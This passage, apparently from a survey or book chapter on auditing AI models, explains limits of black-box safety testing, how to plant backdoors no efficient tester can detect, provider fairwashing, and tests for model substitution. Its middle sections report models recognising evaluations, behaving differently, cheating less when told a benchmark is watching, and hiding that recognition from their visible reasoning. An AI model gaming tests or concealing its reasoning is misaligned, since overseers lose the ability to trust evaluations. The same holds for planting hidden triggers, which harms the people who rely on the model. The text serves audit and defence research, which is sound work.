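### When failures are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong an auditor can be when a model gives no such hints. The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that misbehaves only on inputs containing a trigger. It makes four assumptions.

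- The trigger appears in at most a share ε of test inputs but at least a share δ of real ones, and δ is larger than ε.
- On inputs without the trigger, the unsafe model's outputs are identical to the safe model's.
- On inputs with the trigger, the outputs of the two models are always different.
- The auditor sees only inputs and outputs, and has no sample of real inputs.

The first assumption is often realistic. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested in hardly any snow and then bought by someone in a snowy region. A model that recognises tests would also satisfy this assumption, because its trigger could be any sign that a request is genuine. The second assumption is much more demanding, because it rules out any hint of a problem on other inputs. The third helps the auditor, because one triggered answer is enough to tell the models apart.

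The auditor's task is to estimate the model's average loss in real use, where loss measures how bad an output is on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava first considers a passive auditor, who draws m test inputs at random. For any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of the two models is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

L is the difference between the unsafe model's average loss on inputs with the trigger and its average loss on inputs without it. The factor (1 − ε)^m is the probability that none of the m test inputs contains the trigger, if each independently has a chance of exactly ε of containing it.

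Suppose snow appears in 1 in 10,000 test scenes but in 20% of real ones, and the unsafe model's average loss is 0.5 higher in snow. Its average loss in real use is then 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 higher than the safe model's. After 1,000 random tests, the minimum error is (0.1/4) × 0.9999^1000, or about 0.023. After 30,000 tests, it falls to about 0.001.

There is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 tests includes snow, and then both models produce the same results. An auditor who reports the safe model's loss in that case will be wrong by 0.1 if the model is unsafe. One who reports a value halfway between the two models' losses will be wrong by 0.05 either way. This argument gives a minimum error of about 0.045, twice Srivastava's figure, so the passive auditor's problem is, if anything, worse than the theorem implies.

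Most of the difficulty arises because the test scenes differ from those encountered in use. If 20% of the test scenes had included snow, a few dozen random tests would almost certainly have revealed the problem. An auditor who thought of snow could also test snowy scenes directly.

Srivastava therefore turns to an adaptive auditor, who can choose any input and use earlier answers to choose the next one. The proof now scatters the triggers across all possible inputs with a random hash function, so that every new query has the same chance ε of hitting one, whatever the auditor's strategy. The minimum error in the worst case becomes

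(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This bound is proportional to ε, not δ. Scattering the triggers at random hides them from the auditor, but it also makes them equally rare, on average, in real use. With the numbers from the snow example, the bound is about 0.00001, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the passive bound. An error that small matters only if a single failure could be catastrophic, so for most purposes this theorem is no reason to distrust an adaptive audit.

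Srivastava's strong result against adaptive auditors relies on cryptography. Each input now has two parts, and it counts as a trigger if applying a certain function to the second part gives the first. This one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret called a trapdoor. Someone with the trapdoor can attach a matching second part to every real input, so δ equals 1. An auditor with realistic computing power and no trapdoor has almost no chance of producing a match, even by choosing each query based on earlier answers.

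Cryptographers widely believe that such functions exist but have not proved it. The theorem also requires that the auditor cannot compute the function in the forward direction, a condition that Srivastava calls essential. Otherwise the auditor could create a trigger by picking any second part and computing the first from it. The construction is therefore secure only if both the function itself and the trapdoor stay secret.

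### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already presented a construction that avoids this weakness. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering the input. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps the key to a backdoor. It can then sell applicants a small change that guarantees approval, perhaps to the last digits of the amount they ask for.

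The construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a private key, which produces a valid signature for any message, and a public key, which anyone can use to check a signature but not to forge one. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the ordinary model. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. Almost every input fails the check and gets the ordinary model's answer. If the signature is valid, the added mechanism replaces that answer with whatever the trainer wants.

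Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, a trainer can add such a backdoor to a classifier produced by any training method. An efficient tester who can only send queries cannot tell the altered model from the original, or find even one input on which they differ, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers. "Efficient" means that the tester's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, which covers any practical audit. Seeing some of the trainer's altered inputs would not help the tester create new ones, because the tester cannot use old signatures to work out how to sign a new message.

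If a trigger had to match a single secret 128-bit code, the detection bound implies that random guessing would need about 10³⁹ queries for a 95% chance of success. Sending many queries helps find a failure that occurs on one input in a million, but no feasible number of random queries is likely to find this trigger.

Access to the weights partly changes the result. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the model's description, so an inspector might notice it and rightly suspect a backdoor. But reading the public key does not reveal the private one, so the inspector still could not produce an input that triggers the backdoor and see what it does in operation.

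A second theorem covers backdoors that remain undetectable even to a tester with the complete weights and training data. It applies to a much narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer that use a method called random Fourier features. The trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and trains only the final layer, which combines the hidden layer's outputs.

The dishonest trainer follows the training method exactly but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution. The weights look like ordinary Gaussian noise in most directions but cluster in evenly spaced bands along one secret direction. Adding the secret key to an input shifts the value inside every cosine in the hidden layer by about half a cycle, which reverses each cosine's sign and so reverses the model's answer. Detecting the bands is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices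 (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary Python libraries. None of their statistical tests distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones, but the networks were small and the tests did not adapt to earlier results.

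Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple kind of network, under a different assumption. They do not prove one for large language models, whose training adjusts all the layers many times. They call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor planted in the initial random weights could survive such training. The theorem shows that access to the weights cannot guarantee detection for every kind of model, but inspecting today's language models might still reveal a backdoor.

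An auditor or user may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a method that averages the model's answers to several copies of an input, each with random noise added. If the backdoor depends on a small change to the input, the noise can mask that change. The user must know roughly how large the change could be, and too much noise makes the model less accurate. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that still works.

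### How far the worst cases apply

The theorems of Srivastava and of Goldwasser and colleagues show that some models can have behavior that no practical number of queries would reveal, but not that such models are common. Srivastava says that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. The cryptographic triggers would almost never occur by accident, so someone would have to plant the mechanism and then supply the right inputs. That is a serious concern for a bank whose contractor may be dishonest, but much less so for an auditor looking for unintended bias.

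Accidental failures often leave traces. The models that Angell and colleagues tested usually refused harmful requests but had a small chance of complying, and RareTrap reached very long outputs through moderately long ones. Both findings suggest that the assumption of identical behaviour away from the trigger is too strict for many accidental failures. These failures are not a representative sample, though, because researchers can only study rare failures that some method has found.

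Even deliberately planted triggers can leave traces if the attacker has not tried to hide them. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) asked classifiers based on language models to give a short reason with each label. When a hidden trigger forces the wrong label, the reason tends to have little to do with the text. Their method flags inputs whose words match those of the reason unusually poorly. In tests with two models, five datasets and four common kinds of attack, where each detector was allowed to flag about 5% of clean inputs, it let through fewer successful attacks than any other detector they compared.

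This method can flag a triggered input when one arrives, but it cannot search for an unknown trigger. An auditor testing the model before deployment would still have to send an input that contains the trigger. Attackers can also train the model to give convincing reasons for its false labels. Liu and Zou's additional checks detected some of these attacks but missed others.

Srivastava also offers a positive result for auditors who can look inside the model. It assumes a probe, a test of the model's internal state that indicates whether the trigger is active. The quality of the probe is γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1, where sensitivity is the share of triggered inputs it flags and specificity is the share of other inputs it correctly leaves alone. To estimate the average loss in real use to within r, with a probability of error of at most η, the theorem asks for

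m = (18 / (γ²r²)) ln(12/η)

real inputs and the same number of test inputs. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, γ is 0.8. With r and η both set to 0.05, m is about 62,000. For a poor probe with 60% on both measures, γ is 0.2 and m rises to nearly a million.

An auditor with so many real inputs may not need the probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, running the model on 738 of them and grading the outputs would estimate the average loss with the same accuracy and confidence. The passive auditor in Srivastava's first theorem had neither a probe nor real inputs, and the real inputs alone would have been enough. The comparison therefore does not show that looking inside a model is better than querying it, which would have to be tested by experiment.

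A sample of 62,000 test inputs also seems too small for the method in the theorem, which uses them to measure how badly the model behaves when the trigger is active. If the trigger appears in one test input in 10,000, about six of the 62,000 would contain it. The probe would also wrongly flag about 6,200 ordinary inputs, which would make those six hard to pick out.

A probe might still be useful when people cannot easily judge the outputs, or when it can warn of a trigger before the model acts. But the theorem assumes a working probe, and someone has to build one, usually without any examples of the trigger. For the networks in Goldwasser and colleagues' second theorem, no efficient examination of the weights could even show that there was a backdoor.

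## When the provider or the model can recognise the auditor

Random sampling works only if the model responds to an auditor's questions as it does to everyone else's. A steel bar breaks at the same load whoever tests it, but in a remote audit the provider knows which account sent each question before it produces the answer. It also keeps a log, so it can make each new answer consistent with what it has already told the same auditor.

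A dishonest provider can use these advantages in several ways, the mildest of which is to make real decisions but lie about the reasons for them.

### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan compare a provider that hides the real reasons for its decisions to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of the colour of their skin. Since this is illegal, he invents a reason that the person is likely to accept. The bouncer problem is to work out from his decisions and explanations whether he discriminates. Online services also offer explanations, such as the button Facebook added to show users why they are seeing an advertisement. Researchers found Facebook's explanations incomplete and sometimes misleading.

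The formal version splits each input into legitimate features, l, and discriminatory features, d. The second group holds whatever the provider may not use or does not want to admit using. A classifier C is legitimate if changing the discriminatory features never changes its decision:

C(l, d) = C(l, d′) for all l, d and d′

Any other classifier is discriminatory. An explanation is a general rule that implies the decision, such as "we refuse anyone in disguise". The person who receives it can check that the rule applies to her and leads to the decision she got, but not whether the provider applies the same rule to other people.

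To exploit that gap, a dishonest provider first computes its real, discriminatory decision, y. It then invents a surrogate, a second classifier that uses only legitimate features and also gives y for this person. It returns y with an explanation of the surrogate. The explanation passes both of her checks, and it mentions no discriminatory features because the surrogate uses none. Le Merrer and Trédan call this a public relations attack.

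A suitable surrogate always exists. The crudest one refuses people with exactly this person's legitimate features and accepts everyone else. Its explanation would be unconvincing, but there are many alternatives. Every classifier that uses only legitimate features has an opposite that reverses all its decisions. Exactly one of each pair gives y for this person, so half of all legitimate classifiers are suitable. An honest provider could be using any of them, and would then have sent the same decision with the same explanation. Since she would see the same thing in both cases, no analysis of a single explanation can expose the lie.

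A simplified version of their example shows how to catch a false explanation. A club secretly admits everyone under 60 but refuses older guests who are in disguise. It refuses a woman of 62 who arrives in disguise. To hide the role of her age, the club deletes the question about age from its decision tree and keeps the branch she followed, which leaves the rule "nobody in disguise". That rule fits her case, so she has no grounds for complaint. But the club then admits a man of 49 in the same disguise, which contradicts the rule it gave her.

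The two guests are an incoherent pair because they have the same legitimate features but got different decisions. By definition, a legitimate classifier cannot produce such a pair. A discriminatory classifier must produce at least one, because otherwise the discriminatory features would never change a decision. Finding one pair therefore proves that the provider discriminates. Ruling out discrimination would require testing every possible input, and most models have far too many inputs for that.

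An auditor who compares the two guests needs only the decisions. The comparison is the same as sending a model two job applications that differ only in the name. The proof is therefore a bigger problem for laws that give people a right to an explanation than for auditors, who can ignore explanations and test decisions.

### How many pairs it takes

Le Merrer and Trédan used the German Credit dataset to measure how common incoherent pairs are. The dataset describes 1,000 bank customers by 24 features and labels each a good or bad risk. They trained 30 small neural networks on it, which were about 77% accurate. They treated four features as discriminatory: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. For each of 50 customers kept out of the training data, they replaced the values of these four features with those of each of the other 49 in turn.

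Swapping all four features changed 4.25% of decisions on average. If each pair of applications has that chance of being incoherent, an auditor needs about 106 pairs to have a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair. Swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27% of decisions, so the auditor would need about 1,700 pairs.

Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user could hardly detect the attack. That is true of someone who has been refused a loan and cannot apply another hundred times, but 212 applications is a small audit for a regulator or a consumer group. They suggest that users pool their observations, and point to researchers who studied Uber's surge pricing by running 43 accounts. The average hides a lot of variation, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points across the networks, so some networks would take many more pairs to expose.

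Setting one of the four features to a random value found incoherent pairs more often, 8.09% of the time, but also produced odd profiles that a provider might recognise as fake. That matters because the method relies on the provider giving suspected auditors its real decisions.

### Audits that allow for false answers

A provider that recognises an auditor can change the decisions as well as the reasons. Researchers call it fairwashing when a model appears fair only during audits, and it takes few false answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers an auditor who compares the acceptance rates of two groups and tolerates a gap of up to ε. If the true gap in the sample is g, the provider must alter at least

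(g − ε) × n

answers, where n is the size of the smaller group. Altering one answer in that group moves its acceptance rate by 1/n, the largest step available. With 500 men, 500 women, a true gap of ten percentage points and a limit of five, the provider can pass by altering 25 answers out of 1,000.

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) defines an audit that limits the error a provider can cause by changing its model afterwards. It assumes the auditor knows what class of models the provider is using. Once the auditor has asked its questions, some models in that class are still consistent with all the answers. The audit is ε-manipulation-proof if its estimate is within ε of the true value for every one of them. The provider could then switch to any other consistent model without making the result wrong by more than ε.

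The number of questions the auditor needs depends on how flexible the models are. Suppose a lender accepts everyone above some cut-off on a scale of 1,000 points. The auditor can find the cut-off with ten questions, each halving the remaining range, and then knows every other decision. If instead the lender's model could give any answer to any applicant, asking about 10% of the applicants in each group would not constrain the model's decisions on the other 90%, and even the best estimate of the gap could be off by 90 percentage points. To guarantee an error of at most five percentage points, the auditor would have to ask about 95% of all applicants.

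Godinot and colleagues prove more generally, in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), that if a provider's models can fit any data, no way of choosing the questions beats random sampling. Large neural networks come close to fitting any data, so an auditor who suspects cheating cannot count on adaptive methods such as BAFA to need fewer questions, as they do when the answers are honest.

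The definition also assumes that the provider stands by its answers and will repeat them if asked again. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023, since revised) objects that this assumption avoids the problem of manipulation altogether. The objection is fair for a remote service, because a provider that knows which account is the auditor's can give the auditor one model and customers another, and no customer will see the difference.

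Prior knowledge gives the auditor some protection. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Bourrée and colleagues distinguish the model that users get from the model that the auditor sees. The dishonest provider changes its real answers as little as it can to make them look fair. The auditor has a set of models that she could reasonably expect for the task, and answers that fit none of them suggest tampering.

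Suppose an auditor holds 1,000 old loan cases whose outcomes she knows, and competent models predict about 80% of such outcomes correctly. A provider that alters 25 answers loses at most 2.5 percentage points of accuracy, about as much as chance alone could explain. A provider hiding a larger bias might have to alter 150 answers, which could lower its accuracy to 65% and reveal the manipulation. The auditor's prior knowledge therefore limits how much unfairness a provider can hide, but it doesn't expose small amounts. She also needs to keep the cases private, since a provider that knew them could choose alterations that look plausible. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* relaxes the need for reliable reference data by using a second source that is sometimes wrong.

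The auditor can also repeat some of her questions from accounts that look like ordinary customers'. If the provider has altered 25 of 1,000 answers and she repeats 100 of the questions at random, the chance of hitting at least one altered answer is 1 − 0.975^100, or about 92%. This is simplest for services that always give the same answer to the same question. A chatbot's answers vary, so she would have to compare how often each kind of answer occurs, which takes more queries.

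### The version tested and the version released

A provider can influence an evaluation without altering any answers by choosing which model to submit. Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025, and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score, which put Meta in second place, belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release.

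Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version, but many readers missed it. People who downloaded the weights noticed that the leaderboard's model gave longer and chattier answers than theirs. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that others could judge, and updated its rules. It then added the version Meta had released, which came 32nd. Outsiders could spot the difference within days because they had the released model to compare with the one on the leaderboard.

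Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the Llama 4 release, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025). If 27 equally good models had scores that differed only by luck, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations above their expected score.

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) calls this kind of selection soft manipulation, as opposed to hard manipulation, in which the developer edits a model's parameters by hand. An auditor who receives the training data and code can discover manual edits from the code. The auditor still can't detect soft manipulation this way, because the chosen model really does come from the stated code and data, and the developer need not mention the other models. The paper proposes that developers register their selection procedure in advance, so that auditors can later compare it with the code and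 data.

### When the model recognises the test

All these deceptions require somebody at the provider to cheat. Even if the provider is honest, a model may recognise from the questions that it is being tested and behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Auditors cannot prevent it by opening a second account or downloading the weights, because the clues are in their test material. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that these models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models in a few months.

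AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee AI agents are weakening. Some are weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

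The 96% is how often the possibility of being in a test came up, not how often the model decided that it was in one or acted differently as a result. Some suspicion is also reasonable in a model that developers and institutes test so heavily.

Auditors mostly detect evaluation awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, but models need to write less of it than before. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models could only solve those that would take about six, 凤凰网科技 reported. A model that can solve such problems without writing out its reasoning might also recognise a test without mentioning it.

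The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos found that it recognised tests and adjusted its behaviour with no trace of this in its reasoning. The post also says that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

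Hsu and Arnesen (2026), who work at OpenAI, could compare safety tests with real use. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, looks at how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models made the right choice less often in the tests than in comparable real situations, although one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation and telling it an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the objective.

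An experiment by the blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, points the other way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment that tempts models to cheat on a task. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The two studies are compatible, since peralice's line told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a test. But peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and reports the effect for only one environment.

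An auditor cannot correct for evaluation awareness by marking every result down a little, because the error can go in either direction. OpenAI's tests made its models look worse than they were in use, while a test that revealed its purpose could have made Fable 5.2 look much better than it was.

Making tests more realistic can make them harder for models to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, looked for attempts to sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed cases. They also measured whether models raised the possibility of a test unprompted and, separately, whether they could tell tests from real use when asked. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both could tell the difference when asked, so a model's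 failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one. The simulated workplace was more convincing, as the models could not reliably distinguish its records from those of real deployment. OpenAI's method of replaying the openings of real conversations is also meant to make tests more realistic.

### Rate limits, bans and safe harbours

Rate limits can hinder an audit even when the provider has nothing to hide. At 50 requests a minute, 30,000 queries take ten hours. Under a cap of 1,000 a day, they take a month, and the provider may update the model during that time. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that rate limits can also block the repeated queries that expose incoherent pairs.

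Account bans are a bigger threat to anyone who tests safeguards, because an auditor looking for jailbreaks sends much the same requests as a criminal would. Providers have also banned people who published unwelcome results. The artist Reid Southen, working with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. Midjourney banned him after his first results, and again after he opened a new account and reported more.

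Unannounced audits are especially likely to breach terms of service, which often forbid the multiple accounts, invented identities or automated queries that such audits may need. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by academics who wanted to test job sites for discrimination using fictitious profiles, a US federal court held that violating a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The company can still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

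In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing their findings. Under a technical safe harbour, companies would also not suspend those researchers' accounts. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Criminals could also claim to be researchers, so the proposal would let independent bodies, such as universities, vouch for applicants, and would give banned researchers a proper appeal.

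Progress has come mainly through voluntary commitments. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI researchers from the law against bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the exemption would not have removed the researchers' main obstacles, which were account bans and terms of service. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can choose to adopt.

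The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a safety chapter for the most capable models. Developers that sign it promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. The promise protects only evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the developer's policy on disclosing flaws. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

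The code expects developers to publish criteria for evaluators who apply for access. An evaluator who applies gains protection but also tells the developer whose questions to watch for. An appeals process like the one Longpre and colleagues propose would suit unannounced audits better, because an auditor could stay anonymous unless the provider banned the account.

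## Whether a service runs the model it names

When Meta put an unreleased version of Llama 4 on a leaderboard, outsiders noticed because they could compare it with the released weights. The customer of an ordinary API has less evidence. The provider fills in the model name in the reply but may have used another model. Researchers call this model substitution.

The usual motive for substituting another model is to save money. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded prices from $5.00 for a million input tokens on Claude Opus 4.6 down to $0.05 on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba. At those prices, a reseller that charged for Opus and ran Qwen would spend one cent of every dollar it took for input. A less drastic way to save is to run a quantised copy of the right model, with weights rounded to fewer bits so that they need less memory.

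An audit finding applies to a model only if that model produced the answers. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 pairs of job applications to a company that claims to host a model called Heron 2, and finds bias against women. If the company was running a cheaper model instead, the finding is still true of its service, and its customers should know about the bias, but the finding is not evidence about Heron 2.

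### The claim as a hypothesis test

One answer can rarely settle the matter, because most services sample their tokens at random and two different models can both reply "Bom dia". The auditor has to compare distributions. Write P(y | x) for the probability that the named model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) for the probability that the endpoint gives it. The null hypothesis is that the service is what it claims to be:

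H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x in the test and every answer y

The auditor collects answers from the service and from the model it claims to run. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, she rejects the null hypothesis that they come from the same distribution. If the model's weights are open, she can collect its answers by running a copy on her own machine.

Two rates describe a test of whether an endpoint runs the model it names. The false-alarm rate is the chance of flagging an endpoint that does, and the power is the chance of flagging one that doesn't. Both rates are needed to judge a test, since a test that never flags an endpoint has no false alarms but also no power. When power is low, passing the test is very little evidence that the endpoint runs the named model.

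### Names, wording and probabilities

Asking the model its name is the easiest check, but it is unreliable. A dishonest provider can add a hidden system prompt that tells a small model to call itself Claude. Even without such a prompt, a model can get its own name wrong, for example because its training text contained answers from another company's chatbot.

A text classifier is harder to fool. The auditor collects answers from two known models, trains a classifier to tell them apart by their wording, and applies it to the endpoint's answers. This can work for models from different developers, which often phrase things differently. But when Cai and colleagues tried it on quantised models and their originals, the classifiers did about as well as guessing. This result does not rule out a difference in wording. Two models that differ by a few percentage points in how often they choose a word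 will mostly produce interchangeable answers, and judging those answers one at a time fails to combine the small amount of evidence in each.

Log probabilities reveal such small differences with far fewer queries. Heron 2 began its Portuguese greeting with "Bom" 93% of the time. If a quantised copy does so 90% of the time, an auditor who sees only text needs about 630 answers for an 80% chance of noticing, even if she knows the 93% exactly and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate. An API that returns log probabilities would show −0.105 instead of −0.073 in a single reply. But many APIs don't return them, and the auditor must allow some tolerance because honest services on different hardware report slightly different values. She also has to trust the provider she is auditing to report the values truthfully.

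### Model equality testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text and pools the evidence from many answers. It starts with a measure of similarity, k, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares similarity within each set of answers with similarity between the sets:

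MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are independent answers from the reference copy, and z and z′ are independent answers from the endpoint, all to the same prompt. E stands for the average. If P and Q are equal, the three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

In a small example of the calculation, an auditor asks for three words to complete "The cat sat on", counting each word as a token. The reference copy returns "the red mat" and "the old mat", and the endpoint returns "a red rug" and "a big rug". The two answers within each set match in two positions. Across the sets, one of the four possible pairs matches in one position ("red") and the others in none, so the average is 0.25. The estimated MMD is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5.

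To judge whether 3.5 is large, the auditor regroups the four answers and recalculates the estimate. The answers can be split into two pairs in three ways, and if the endpoint runs the model it names, each split is equally likely to give the highest value. The other two splits give −1 and −2.5. (An estimate can be negative, although the true MMD cannot.) The real split gives the highest value, but this would happen by chance one time in three, so it doesn't prove that the endpoint runs a different model. With ten answers on each side there are 92,378 splits, enough that a real difference can be distinguished from chance.

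This measure compares words only position by position, so it can miss differences in how they are combined. If the reference copy returns "red mat" half the time and "old rug" the other half, while the endpoint returns "red rug" and "old mat" equally often, each position has the same mix of words and the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation in exchange for statistical power with few samples. A stricter measure that counts only identical answers would catch the difference, but long answers hardly ever repeat exactly.

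Simulations of the test used 25 Wikipedia passages as prompts, with ten continuations of each, up to 50 tokens long. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power was 77.4% against models that had been quantised or altered to add a hidden watermark to their text. It had much less power to tell 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. When a completely different model was swapped in, power was usually close to 100%, but it fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family. The test could also detect fine-tuning on computer code, even though all the prompts were encyclopedia text.

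Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of the four on Amazon's Bedrock, while Microsoft's Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed every test. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The researchers disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and state that none of the companies learned of the research before publication.

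Some of the differences were large. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference copy as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The size of a difference does not show its cause, however. Perplexity's answers were unusually uniform. All three sample continuations of a passage about a book of film interviews gave the publisher and year as St. Martin's Press, 1988, while the reference copy's answers varied. A lower temperature than the auditors had requested could produce that uniformity even if the weights were correct. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters outputs, so customers could not have known what to expect.

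### Honest differences

A provider that runs the right weights can still fail a strict test, partly because of rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the result. At three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if the 4s are added one at a time, but to 1,010 if they are added together first. The order can change with the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. The effect on the token scores is tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can change which one the model outputs, and everything after that token may then differ.

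Rounding can also cause faults. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, and the two sets of steps sometimes ranked different tokens as most likely. Anthropic added a workaround, and removing it in August 2025 exposed one of the faults that made Claude's answers worse that month.

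Providers also choose their own settings. They may change the temperature, add a system prompt, or apply a presence penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. Customers often don't know about these choices. An auditor who counts them as legitimate has to replace the single reference distribution with a set C of permitted configurations, and the hypothesis becomes

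H₀: for some configuration c in C, Q = P_c

where P_c is the named model's distribution under configuration c. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. Gao and colleagues used a small one, with two members: they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the weights.

Ignoring other settings can lead an audit to flag many honest endpoints. When Fang and colleagues ran the MMD test on honest endpoints under ordinary conditions, it wrongly flagged 1 of 16. They then tried five models under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents, and it wrongly flagged 29 of 30. They were promoting a rival method, but the result fits what the test measures, since it detects any change in the distribution of answers, including one caused by a new system prompt.

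Widening the null hypothesis can let smaller substitutions go undetected, because the alarm threshold must be high enough that even the most unusual configuration in C does not trigger it.

### Catching partial substitution

A careful cheat would replace only some of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. If a fraction ε of requests go to a substitute with distribution R, the endpoint's distribution is

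Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

If an endpoint replaces a fraction ε of the named model's answers with a substitute's, its average moves a fraction ε of the way towards the substitute's average. The MMD is a squared distance between averages, so MMD(P, Q) = ε² MMD(P, R), where P, Q and R are the output distributions of the named model, the endpoint and the substitute. Replacing 10% of the answers therefore gives 1% of the signal that replacing all of them would.

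In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) at TokenRhythm Technologies look for individual answers that the named model would have been unlikely to write. They reason that a legitimate change of settings shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model adds a few very odd ones. Their audit collects one answer to each of 200 different prompts, then takes three steps.

The first is to score each answer. The auditor runs her own copy of the named model over the returned text and notes, at every position, the surprisal of the token that appears there, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. She subtracts the average surprisal that the model itself would produce at that position. Adding up these differences and dividing by their standard deviation gives the score

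z = Σₜ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal at position t, Hₜ its expected value and σₜ² its variance. Take an answer of ten tokens in which the model always had two options, with probabilities of 90% and 10%. It would pick the unlikely option once on average. An answer with three unlikely tokens scores 2.1, and one with four scores 3.2.

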